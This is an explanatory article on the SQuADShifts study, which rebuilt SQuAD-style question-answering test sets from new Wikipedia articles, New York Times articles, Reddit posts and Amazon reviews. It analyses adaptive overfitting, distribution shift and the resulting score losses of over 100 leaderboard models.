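# Natural distribution shift in extractive question answering: new test sets built like SQuAD

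## SQuAD, its scores, and what a new test set can reveal

Extractive question answering means answering a question about a passage by selecting a span of consecutive words from it. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, is among the most closely studied benchmarks for the task. It pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that paid workers wrote about them, and for years research groups competed to build the model with the highest score on its test questions. That score covers only one source of text and one fixed set of questions. To find out how well such scores carry over to new data, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, followed SQuAD's procedure to build four new test sets, one each from new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, and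 ran more than 100 existing models on them.

### The task and the dataset

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrate the *SQuAD* task with a short passage that describes precipitation as condensed water vapor "that falls under gravity". One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the correct answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right clause and understand that "under" indicates a cause here, though it more often indicates a place. The reader gets no list of options, and any span in the passage could be the answer.

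The Stanford group built the dataset from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of a page's prominence based on links between pages. These articles yielded 23,215 paragraphs. The group put 80 percent of the articles into a training set, 10 percent into a development set for tuning models, and 10 percent into a test set, so no test paragraph comes from an article that also supplied training questions.

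Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers. The form disabled copying and pasting and carried a reminder to use their own words. A model could answer a question that repeated the paragraph's wording by matching strings. This process produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For the development and test sets, other workers read each question with its paragraph and marked the shortest span that answered the question, so each question has at least three answers. For 2.6 percent of these questions, at least one of the extra workers found no answer in the paragraph.

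SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. Miller and colleagues used version 1.1, which had been public for longer, so overuse had more time to affect it. The version 1.1 test set has 9,533 questions.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD uses two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, the spans that the workers marked. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The official scoring script, a copy of which Hugging Face hosts, first lower-cases both answers and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then ignores word order and counts the words that the two answers share. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference words that also occur in the prediction, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

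$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model gains little by selecting a whole sentence to cover the answer. If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. The score for a test set is the average over its questions, usually given out of 100.

The precipitation passage, for example, describes droplets merging through collision with "other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud", and one question asks where droplets collide with ice crystals. The reference answer is "within a cloud". Suppose a second worker marked only "a cloud", and a model predicts "ice crystals within a cloud". Without the article "a", the prediction has four words.

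| Reference answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within a cloud | within, cloud | 2/4 | 2/2 | 66.7 |
| a cloud | cloud | 1/4 | 1/1 | 40.0 |

For this question, the model gets the higher of the two F1 values, 66.7, and an exact match score of 0. An answer that is too short lowers recall instead of precision. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021), a course handout, gives the example of "Einstein" against the reference "Albert Einstein", which has 100 percent precision, 50 percent recall, and again an F1 of 66.7.

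The scores depend partly on the habits of the people who marked the answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared workers' answers, most mismatches came from optional words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Workers who chose these two spans agree about the answer, but scoring one span against the other gives an F1 of only two-thirds. If the workers behind a new test set preferred longer spans, every model's F1 would fall on that set, even if the models understood the text just as well.

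### A secret test set and a public leaderboard

Stanford publishes the training and development questions with their answers but keeps the test set secret. A team submits its model, the organisers run it on the test questions, and the score goes on a public leaderboard. The submissions run on CodaLab, a platform that stores a model's code and the computing environment it needs. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, pointed out that old submissions can therefore be rerun on new test sets, including sets from new kinds of text. Miller and colleagues did this three years later.

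The arrangement let teams compare models on data that nobody could train on, and scores rose quickly. The 2016 paper's model, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, had reached 51.0 F1 on version 1.0 of the data. The earliest leaderboard entries for version 1.1, from August 2016, scored 67.7 and 70.7. XLNet, a language model from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University, reached 95.1 in May 2019, and the top entry, from July 2021, scored 95.7. The leaderboard lists human performance as 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1, and by the end of September 2018 some models had exceeded both.

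Although the test questions are hidden, the scores are public, and each score reveals a little about the questions. Teams keep the ideas that did well, drop the others, and submit again. In the spring of 2017 alone, 162 student teams from one Stanford course spent four weeks competing on the hidden test set. After years of this, some of the apparent progress could come from choices that happen to suit these particular 9,533 questions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and the obvious way to check for it is to write new questions.

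### Splitting the gap between two test sets

A model could do worse on the new questions for several reasons. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) separated these reasons for image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and Miller and colleagues adopted their method.

Let $S$ be the old test set and $S'$ the new one. Each is a sample from a distribution, $\mathcal{D}$ or $\mathcal{D}'$, which one can picture as the endless supply of questions that the same procedure would yield on the same source of text. Write $L$ for a model's loss, meaning its average error, for instance 100 minus F1. Then

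$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

As algebra this is trivial, since the inner terms cancel. The use of it lies in what each bracket measures:

- The adaptivity gap is the difference between the loss on the old test questions and the loss on the whole supply they came from. If years of selection have favored models that suit $S$, then $L_S$ is too low.
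- The distribution gap is the systematic effect of moving from one supply of questions to the other, with no luck involved.
- The generalization gap is the luck of the draw in the new sample. No model had any contact with $S'$ before the test, so ordinary sampling statistics apply, and on the new Wikipedia set the 95 percent confidence intervals average ±0.6 F1.

Suppose a model scores 90 F1 on the old test set and 85.4 on the new one. It would score 88 on all possible questions of the old kind and 85 on all possible questions of the new kind. An experimenter sees only the two test scores, which differ by 4.6 points. That drop consists of 2 points of adaptive overfitting and 3 points of distribution shift, less 0.4 points of good luck on the new sample.

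A new test set from the same source avoids this problem in principle. If the new questions come from Wikipedia and are collected by the same procedure, $\mathcal{D}'$ equals $\mathcal{D}$ and the distribution gap is zero. Sampling error is small, so any sizeable drop is the adaptivity gap. But no rebuild is exact. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures closely and still found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the old distributions. A single model's drop on the rebuilt set could therefore come from overfitting or from slightly harder questions.

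Testing many models helps distinguish overfitting from a change in question difficulty. Later models have gone through more rounds of selection on the same test set, so overfitting should inflate their old scores the most. New scores plotted against old scores would then rise at first and flatten toward the top. Harder questions alone give no reason to expect that shape. If old and new scores nearly agree for every model, both effects are probably small. Easier new questions could in theory hide overfitting, but the two effects would have to roughly cancel for models of very different age and quality.

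The adaptivity gap depends only on $S$ and $\mathcal{D}$, so for a given model it is the same whichever new test set is used for comparison. If it is close to zero when measured with fresh Wikipedia questions, it cannot explain a drop in score on product reviews.

### Changing the text and little else

Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source and process as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A natural distribution shift comes from collecting real text elsewhere, without altering examples to defeat a model. An adversarial test set consists of examples written, altered or selected because models fail on them, such as passages with a misleading sentence added. Selected examples are a borderline case. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* counts a set of photographs that a model had misclassified as a natural shift,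 because nobody had altered them. For question answering, it seems more useful to classify a test set by whether model failures shaped it, which would make such a set adversarial.

Before 2020, researchers had tested SQuAD models on other question answering datasets, and the models often did worse. But those datasets differ from SQuAD in far more than their text. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) lists sixteen question answering datasets, including SQuAD. SearchQA takes its questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and its passages from Google searches. NaturalQuestions uses queries typed into Google, and RACE uses English exams from China. A quiz writer who has never seen the passage asks a different sort of question from a SQuAD worker with the paragraph on the screen. DROP and HotpotQA use Wikipedia,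 as SQuAD does, so lower scores on them can hardly be due to the source of the text.

The answering interface and the workers also changed, which changed the style of the answers. Human F1 on NewsQA, a dataset built on CNN articles, differs by 10 points from human F1 on SQuAD. Some of a model's drop in score on NewsQA must therefore come from the questions and the way answers were marked, and testing on NewsQA alone cannot show how much comes from the news articles.

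Miller and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and changed the source text. This is a much cleaner comparison, but changing the text also changes the questions, because a worker reading a saucepan review asks about different things than one reading an encyclopedia article.

### The trend across models

Each model can be plotted as a point, with its SQuAD score on the horizontal axis and its score on the new test set on the vertical axis. A model that scores the same on both lies on the diagonal. Recht and colleagues found that image classifiers fell close to a single straight line below the diagonal, and Miller and colleagues found similar lines for SQuAD models. A model's new score can therefore be predicted from its old one. If the line has a slope of 1, all models lose the same number of points. On a steeper line, each additional point on SQuAD corresponds to more than one point on the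 new set, so better models lose less.

Percentages are an awkward scale for drawing such lines. Going from 50 to 55 removes a tenth of the remaining error and going from 90 to 95 removes half of it, yet both steps have the same length on the plot. The probit scale corrects for this by plotting a score $p$, written as a fraction, at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A score of 50 percent is plotted at 0, 90 percent at 1.28 and 95 percent at 1.64. This makes the step from 90 to 95 nearly three times as long as the step from 50 to 55, and puts 100 percent at infinity. Because F1 is an average of partial credits, there is no theoretical reason to use this particular scale for it, but the points usually lie closer to a line when it is used. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which has much the same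 effect.

The trend also changes what it should mean to call a model robust. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{score}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{score}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the new score that the baseline trend predicts for a model with that old score. Take an invented trend on the plain percentage scale, on which models scoring 80 on SQuAD get 65 on a new set and models scoring 90 get 80. Model A goes from 80 to 70, and model B goes from 90 to 80. Both drop 10 points. The trend predicts 65 for A, which therefore has an effective robustness of 5 points. It predicts 80 for B, whose effective robustness is zero: B's smallish drop is simply what comes with a SQuAD score of 90.

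B is still the better model, beating A by 10 points on both test sets. But A does better on unfamiliar text than its SQuAD score would predict, which hints that something in its design or training helps there. The same thing might help a stronger model.

Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line. Awadalla and colleagues fit it to models that had all their parameters fine-tuned on SQuAD, so those models have an effective robustness of about zero by construction. A model's distance from the line means very little unless the models used to fit the line fall close to it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports precise trends for many shifts in image data, but on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent.

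## Rebuilding the test set: the protocol and the fresh Wikipedia sample

Miller and colleagues wanted test sets comparable with SQuAD's, so they repeated its 2016 procedure as closely as they could, partly with the original code, which the SQuAD team gave them. The four new sets are called SQuADShifts. One of them, New-Wiki, is the control for the other three because its text comes from Wikipedia, as SQuAD's does.

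### Choosing the passages

For New-Wiki, the team drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 prominent Wikipedia articles used for SQuAD, leaving out any that appear in SQuAD's training or development data. They used the text as it stood around June 16, 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that later edits could not affect the scores.

The New York Times (NYT) set draws on all articles the newspaper published in 2015. The team collected them through the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, using the same snapshot date as for Wikipedia, and discarded foreign-language articles. For the Reddit set, they sampled from all posts made in January 2016, kept those marked safe for work, and removed some other inappropriate posts by hand. They joined each post's title to its body and replaced every link with the word LINKREMOVED. The Amazon set uses reviews of "Home and Kitchen"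 products from an existing research collection.

These texts vary widely in length, and a longer passage has more wrong spans to choose from. Newspaper paragraphs are much shorter than Wikipedia paragraphs, so the team randomly merged some of them with the paragraph that followed. Then, for all four sources, they sampled passages so that the distribution of character lengths exactly matched SQuAD's. The Reddit and Amazon passages still contain slightly more words.

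The team matched the paragraph lengths in the actual SQuAD data, which differ from the published description. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe discarding all paragraphs under 500 characters, but they adopted that rule midway through the collection, so SQuAD contains shorter ones too. Because of the length matching, the Amazon set represents reviews about as long as a Wikipedia paragraph, which may not be typical of Amazon reviews.

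### Writing and answering the questions

The new workers saw the same interface and instructions as the workers in 2016. As in 2016, they had to live in the United States or Canada, have completed at least 1,000 tasks, and have had 97 percent of their work accepted. The recommended time was again four minutes per paragraph, for up to five questions. Pay rose from \$9 to \$9.60 an hour to keep up with inflation.

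The instructions include a sample paragraph about the singer Beyoncé, with examples of good and bad questions. "How old was she at his first concert?" is bad because the pronouns are ambiguous. A question about where and when she presented an award is bad because it has two parts, and one about her other musical influences is bad because the answer is a list of nine names. The good examples have answers like "2006" and "vocal runs". These instructions encourage workers to write short factual questions about any kind of text, which helps keep the questions similar in form across different subjects.

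At least two other workers then answered each question. The team cleaned the data as the SQuAD team had, fixing the whitespace around answers, removing malformed answers, and dropping every document that averaged fewer than two questions per paragraph.

| Test set | Source text | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD development | Wikipedia | 48 | 10,570 |
| SQuAD test | Wikipedia | 46 | 9,533 |
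| New-Wiki | Wikipedia, as of June 2016 | 48 | 7,938 |
| NYT | New York Times, 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Home and Kitchen reviews | 1,909 | 9,885 |

TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the released data, *squadshifts*, lists the same question counts for the four new sets as the paper. New-Wiki has about 165 questions per article, while Reddit and Amazon have about five per post or review. New-Wiki therefore covers few topics for its number of questions.

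### Departures from the original protocol

Miller and colleagues name two differences from the 2016 procedure. The SQuAD team recruited workers through Daemo, a platform that ran on top of Mechanical Turk. Daemo had since shut down, so the new team used Mechanical Turk directly. They also gave each worker at most five paragraphs, because workers preferred smaller tasks. In 2016, one worker handled a whole article, which could be long. The SQuAD paper includes a sample screen from an article on oxygen, headed "Paragraph 1 of 43".

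Someone who reads 43 paragraphs about oxygen learns the subject, probably gets tired of it, and writes every question about that article with the same habits. With short tasks, more people write questions about each article. It's hard to guess whether this makes the questions easier or harder.

The two papers also report different times for the additional answers, although Miller and colleagues describe the time per task as unchanged. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended that workers answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, while Miller and colleagues' 2020 paper reports one minute per question. Workers with more time might mark the beginnings and ends of answers differently.

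Details like these can have surprisingly large effects. Recht and colleagues built three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of new photographs. The sets differed in how often crowdworkers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the picking rates were closest to the original's, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently picked photographs.

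Miller and colleagues used New-Wiki to check whether their changes to the SQuAD procedure mattered. If the five-paragraph limit or the missing platform had made the questions much harder, models would do much worse on New-Wiki than on SQuAD. The NYT, Reddit and Amazon questions were collected the same way as New-Wiki, so comparing them with New-Wiki, and not only with SQuAD, removes most of any effect the process had. The most direct test, which they did not run, would be to have workers write questions on the same paragraphs under both procedures.

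### Scores on the new Wikipedia questions

The models scored almost as well on New-Wiki as on SQuAD, losing 1.5 F1 points on average, and 95 percent of them scored within 2.7 points of their old score. A line fitted to the new scores as a function of the old ones has a slope of 0.92 and an $R^2$ of 0.99. For comparison, the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested lost 3 to 15 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on a rebuilt ImageNet.

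The ranking hardly changes either, and XLNet is first on both sets. The exceptions include one version of the MARS model, which loses 3.9 points and drops twelve places, and a much weaker model, RQA+IDR, which loses 3.8 points.

The small average hides a pattern, which appears when the published results are averaged by score range, leaving out five models from a separate competition:

| F1 on SQuAD | Models | Average loss on New-Wiki |
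|---|---|---|
| 90 and above | 23 | 2.2 |
| 85 to 90 | 27 | 2.0 |
| 80 to 85 | 27 | 1.3 |
| 70 to 80 | 20 | 0.6 |

Several models with SQuAD scores between 72 and 77 lose nothing, and XLNet loses 2.7 points. Only two models score below 70, and they lose 2.0 and 0.7 points.

Exact match falls by 4.6 points on average, more than F1 does. Replacing a right answer with a completely wrong one lowers both measures equally, so many of the new misses must be partial. If 4.6 questions in every hundred went from an exact match to a partial match and nothing else changed, a loss of 1.5 F1 would mean that those answers kept about two-thirds of their credit, as in the "monsoon trough" example. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from disagreement over where an answer begins and ends.

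### Why overfitting should bend the curve

Suppose three successive models score 80, 88 and 94 on the SQuAD test set, but would score 80, 86 and 88 on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Of the 8 points the second model gains on the test set, 6 carry over to the similar questions, but only 2 of the third model's further 6 points do. On a plot of new scores against old ones, the curve flattens toward the right. Late gains are especially suspect because they are small and a larger part of each is likely to be luck with the particular test questions.

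The New-Wiki results don't flatten like this. The AllenNLP version of BiDAF, an early neural model, scores 77.2 on SQuAD. An extended version with self-attention and better word representations scores 85.9, and XLNet scores 95.1. Going from BiDAF to the extended version adds 8.7 points on SQuAD and 7.3 on New-Wiki. Going from there to XLNet adds 9.2 and 8.5, so the later progress carried over at least as well as the earlier progress. The averages in the table also support this, since the loss grows by only 0.2 points between the two highest groups.

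However, a straight line does not rule out adaptive overfitting, because the points would also lie on one, with a slope below 1, if the adaptivity gap grew linearly with the score. Recht and colleagues had stronger evidence for images, with slopes of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, "the opposite of the standard overfitting scenario". SQuAD's slope is only 0.92, so a ten-point gain on SQuAD brings about 9.2 points on New-Wiki, and the slope alone doesn't explain the 0.8-point difference.

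### The development set as a second check

Comparing SQuAD's development and test sets avoids the problem of imperfect replication, because they were split at random from a single collection and so have the same source, workers and procedure. They differ in how much they have been used, since researchers constantly consult the public development questions while building a model.

If heavy reuse of the development set inflated scores much, models would score noticeably higher on it than on the test set. Miller and colleagues found that the two scores match closely for all but three models, with a slope of 0.97. This is good evidence that reuse didn't inflate test scores much either, because teams had far fewer chances to fit their models to the test set.

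The three exceptions are XLNet-123++ and two versions of Common-sense Governed BERT-123. Their developer had trained all three directly on the development set. The fact that they stand out confirms that the comparison can detect inflated scores. The extra training seems to have done little for XLNet-123++ elsewhere. It has the same F1 as XLNet-123 on the SQuAD test set, 94.9, and beats it by only 0.1 on New-Wiki.

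The comparison can't detect overfitting that affects both sets equally. It also doesn't measure whether models have learned habits that suit the whole SQuAD collection, such as marking answers the way SQuAD's workers liked to. Such habits would be a real limitation of the models, but unrelated to reusing the test set.

### Why the strongest models lose the most

Overfitting could explain the growing gap, since the highest-scoring models are mostly the latest. Poorer reference answers in the new set would produce the same pattern, because a model can only lose credit on questions it would otherwise have answered well, and higher-scoring models have more of these.

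A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the New-Wiki questions have such poor reference answers that every model gets about the same average credit $c$ on them, and that the other questions are just like SQuAD's. Then

$$\text{F1}_{\text{new}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{F1}_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon c$$

This is a straight line with slope $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.08$ and $c = 65$, a model loses 2.4 points if it scores 95 on SQuAD, 1.6 if it scores 85, and 0.8 if it scores 75. These values are close to the observed losses, even though the calculation assumes no overfitting. Real models wouldn't all get the same credit on the bad questions, and the two constants were chosen to fit, so this shows only that noisy answers could by themselves explain the losses.

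The best evidence for that explanation is how people scored. Three of the researchers answered questions from the SQuAD development set and from New-Wiki, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4, the same 2.7-point drop as XLNet's. Nobody had selected these readers for their scores on SQuAD's test questions, so something about the new questions or their reference answers must have lowered their average, and it would presumably lower a strong model's score by about as much.

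The team's own inspection gives weaker support. In random samples of 192 questions, they judged about seven New-Wiki questions (3.6 percent) and three SQuAD questions (1.6 percent) ambiguous, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing faulty questions and answers by hand raised the models' New-Wiki scores by an average of 0.86 points, though similar cleaning might have raised their SQuAD scores too.

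This evidence makes noisy answers the more likely cause, but it can't show that there was no overfitting. Each reader's score is uncertain by more than a point in either direction, so the human loss can't rule out an adaptivity gap of, for example, half a point for the best models. Recht and colleagues also note that overfitting could inflate every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. On SQuAD, where many weak models lose nothing, the new questions would then have to be just easy enough to offset the overfitting.

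Luck in the choice of articles could also matter. The usual confidence intervals of about ±0.6 F1 treat the questions as independent, but New-Wiki's questions come from only 48 articles, some harder than others. If a model's average F1 varied between articles with a standard deviation of 5 points, an invented but plausible figure, the difference between two such sets would have a standard error of about 1 point. An average loss of 1.5 points would then not be surprising. Settling this would require a second hidden test set, split off at random from the original collection in 2016 and left untouched.

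### Why so much reuse did so little harm

Choosing the best score from many submissions inflates it only modestly. With this many questions, a score has a standard error of about 0.3 F1. If 100 equally good models made independent errors, the luckiest would exceed its true level by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.75 points. Teams that build on one another's lucky choices could in principle accumulate much more inflation, which is why warnings based on the theory of adaptive data analysis are so pessimistic.

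But real models don't make independent errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this as part of the explanation. If two models give nearly the same answers, picking the one with the higher score gains little from luck. Recht and colleagues similarly suggest that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models. They also mention the Ladder, an algorithm that protects a competition by restricting how participants interact with the test set. Its inventors think researchers may unintentionally follow something like it.

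### Test-set reuse in other language benchmarks

In most other replications and experiments, reusing a test set to choose between models also did little damage. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, rebuilt a test set that researchers had used for almost 20 years to measure how well models find names in news text. They replaced its Reuters articles from December 1996 with Reuters articles from December 2020 and tested more than 20 models. The slope was 2.7, which they read as evidence against adaptive overfitting.

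That conclusion is a little hasty, because the newer models had often learned from more recent text, which would help them on articles from 2020 whether or not they were overfitted. Their other check is more convincing. They re-split the original data at random, so that the new test set had the same distribution as the old one, and retrained the models. One older model that had lost 20 percent of its F1 on the 2020 articles gained 2.5 percent on the new split.

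Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of deliberately misusing the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks, and compared choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, by the score on separate validation data with choosing them by the score on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but the inflation was usually no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed. On a paraphrase-detection task, the inflation slightly exceeded that variation for four of the eight models. The experiment covers one choice among 30 random settings, which is much simpler than years of competition.

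The results for large language models look different, mainly because test questions can end up in their training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic word problems. People solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in the same time. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's test problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) compared 20 models on a public set of questions about common misconceptions and a newly written equivalent, and also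 found inflated scores on the public set.

These gaps are hard to explain for the same reason as the gap on New-Wiki. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a drop on GSM8k's replacement could come from memorization, imperfect matching, harder problems, or models having learned GSM8k's surface conventions, and that scores alone can't separate these causes. The models on the SQuAD leaderboard were much less likely to have memorized the test questions, because Stanford had never published them. Zhang and colleagues also kept their new problems private at first to prevent memorization, whereas anyone can download SQuADShifts with its answers.

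## Scores of over 100 models on news, Reddit and product reviews

The models lost an average of 1.5 F1 points on new Wikipedia questions, 3.8 on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. A model's SQuAD score predicted its score on each new set quite well, and models with higher SQuAD scores lost fewer points on Reddit and Amazon.

### The models

Research groups submitted these models to the SQuAD leaderboard between 2016 and 2019. XLNet has the highest score on SQuAD, 95.1 F1, and UnsupervisedQA V1 has the lowest, 54.7. Miller and colleagues reran every submission on CodaLab with its original weights, settings, commands and software environment, without adapting any model to the new text.

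The older models, such as BiDAF, learned the task mostly from SQuAD's training questions. Most of the models above 90 F1 are newer and build on a pre-trained language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. These models learn from large amounts of unlabeled text before they train on SQuAD.

Some submissions would not run on every set. The published tables have scores for 99 leaderboard models on NYT, 91 on Reddit and 107 on Amazon, so the three averages cover slightly different groups of models. This hardly affects the comparison, since the 91 models with Reddit scores lose an average of 17.1 points on Amazon, close to the 17.4 for all 107.

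### Average losses

| Test set | Average F1 loss | Average EM loss | Slope of the F1 line | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT | 3.8 | 5.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 20.0 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 24.8 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Exact match falls further than F1 on all three sets, as it did on New-Wiki. By a rough calculation, answers that stopped matching exactly on New-Wiki kept about two-thirds of their F1 credit. On Reddit and Amazon, they kept only about 30 percent, so many of the new errors must be answers from the wrong part of the passage.

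For strong models, the news articles are much easier than the average suggests. BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, scores 90.6 on NYT and 90.8 on New-Wiki. XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet, scores 92.8 on NYT and 92.2 on New-Wiki. Most of the drop in these models' NYT scores also occurs on new Wikipedia articles, so the switch to newspaper text seems to have almost no effect on them.

BERT-Large drops to 81.2 on Reddit and 80.8 on Amazon, about ten points below its New-Wiki score. Its score on Amazon's kitchen product reviews is close to the 81.0 that a much simpler model, BiDAF with self-attention, gets on Wikipedia.

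### What a slope above 1 means

If $x$ is a model's SQuAD score and the fitted line is $y = a + bx$, the predicted loss is

$$x - y = (1-b)\,x - a$$

Each extra point on SQuAD therefore changes the loss by $1-b$ points, where $b$ is the slope. On NYT the slope is 1.02, so the loss is nearly the same for all models. On Amazon the slope is 1.36, so each extra SQuAD point reduces the loss by 0.36 points.

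Averaging the published results by score range, again without the five models from a separate competition, shows the same pattern without a fitted line:

| F1 on SQuAD | Average loss on NYT | on Reddit | on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and above | 3.1 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| 85 to 90 | 3.9 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| 80 to 85 | 4.2 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| 70 to 80 | 3.8 | 16.5 | 20.9 |
| Below 70 (two models) | 3.4 | 10.4 | 13.9 |

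Among models that score at least 70 F1 on SQuAD, the Reddit and Amazon losses shrink steadily as SQuAD scores rise. One would expect the losses to grow if the later models had gained their points by fitting quirks of Wikipedia. The two weakest models don't follow the pattern, but they are too few to say much about low-scoring models in general.

BERT-Large drops 11.9 points, from 92.7 on SQuAD to 80.8 on Amazon, while the AllenNLP version of BiDAF drops 21.0, from 77.2 to 56.2. BERT-Large's lead over BiDAF therefore grows from 15.5 points on SQuAD to 24.6 on Amazon, which gives a slope between the two models of $24.6/15.5 = 1.59$, well above the fitted slope of 1.36. Between BiDAF and a weaker model called UQA, which drops from 64.0 to 46.0, the slope is only $10.2/13.2 = 0.77$. The points on the Amazon plot therefore follow a curve that gets steeper toward the right, and a straight line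 can only approximate it.

The straight line also gives impossible scores when extended. The 107 models average 84.3 on SQuAD and 66.9 on Amazon. On a line through that point with a slope of 1.36, a model would need a SQuAD score of 101 to reach 90 on Amazon.

### The same losses on the probit scale

The probit scale, which plots a score $p$ at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, removes most of this curvature. For the two models:

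| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | $\Phi^{-1}$(SQuAD) | $\Phi^{-1}$(Amazon) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 1.454 | 0.871 | 0.583 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 0.745 | 0.156 | 0.589 |

On the probit scale, the two models' losses of 11.9 and 21.0 points when moving to Amazon reviews become 0.58 and 0.59, which are nearly equal. BiDAF loses more percentage points because it starts nearer the middle of the range, where the same probit distance covers more percentage points.

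The fit improves where scores drop a lot. $R^2$ rises from 0.89 to 0.94 on Amazon and from 0.91 to 0.94 on Reddit. On NYT it falls from 0.97 to 0.96, which is unsurprising because the two scales are hard to tell apart over a shift of a few points.

The slopes vary more than the quality of the fit does. They are 0.89 for NYT, 0.84 for Reddit and 0.95 for Amazon. All three are below 1, so the better models lose slightly more on the probit scale than the weaker ones. BERT-Large also has a larger proportional increase in error than the weaker BiDAF on Amazon. Measured as 100 minus F1, BERT-Large's error rises from 7.3 to 19.2, a factor of 2.6, while BiDAF's rises from 22.8 to 43.8, a factor of 1.9.

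Whether progress on SQuAD made models more robust depends on how one measures robustness. For choosing a model to use on product reviews, the raw scores are the relevant measure, and BERT-Large is far ahead on them. BERT-Large also loses fewer points than BiDAF, but this is weak evidence that it handles unfamiliar text in some way that BiDAF doesn't, because an equal shift for both models on the probit scale would produce such a difference.

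The probit line also gives a more sensible estimate of the SQuAD score a model would need to reach 90 on Amazon. Extrapolating from BERT-Large with a slope of 0.95 gives about 97. That is possible in principle, but Awadalla and colleagues put the human score at around 95 F1, and the top leaderboard entry has 95.7. Models that stay on this trend will probably stop improving on SQuAD before they reach 90 on Amazon.

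### Models far from the line

XLNet, the most striking exception, ranks first on SQuAD and New-Wiki but loses 10.7 F1 points on NYT. Its exact match score falls from 89.9 to 50.9, which moves it from first place to 102nd of 104 on that measure. XLNet-123 loses only 2.2 F1 points and 3.7 exact-match points on NYT. On Reddit, XLNet's exact match score is lower still, at 43.1, while XLNet-123 scores 73.8.

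On NYT, XLNet seems to lose exact matches because it finds the right place in the article but returns slightly the wrong string. It has 35 fewer exact matches per hundred questions than XLNet-123, but its F1 is only 8.4 points lower. If the two models otherwise answer alike, those 35 answers still earned about three-quarters of the F1 credit. Errors about as small as one extra word in a two-word answer, which gives an F1 of 80, would explain the scores.

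This looks more like a fault in how the submission handles text than an inability to answer questions about news. XLNet does well on the New-Wiki paragraphs, which went through SQuAD's own processing code, and the paragraphs from other sources may have been formatted slightly differently. Miller and colleagues tested one possible difference by normalizing Unicode characters and replacing Unicode punctuation with plain equivalents, but the large drop remained, and its cause is still unknown.

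Two BERT submissions, BERT+MT and BERT+WWM+MT, have a milder version of the same problem. They lose 7.8 and 9.2 exact-match points on NYT, compared with 3.7 for BERT-Large, although their F1 losses on Amazon are typical.

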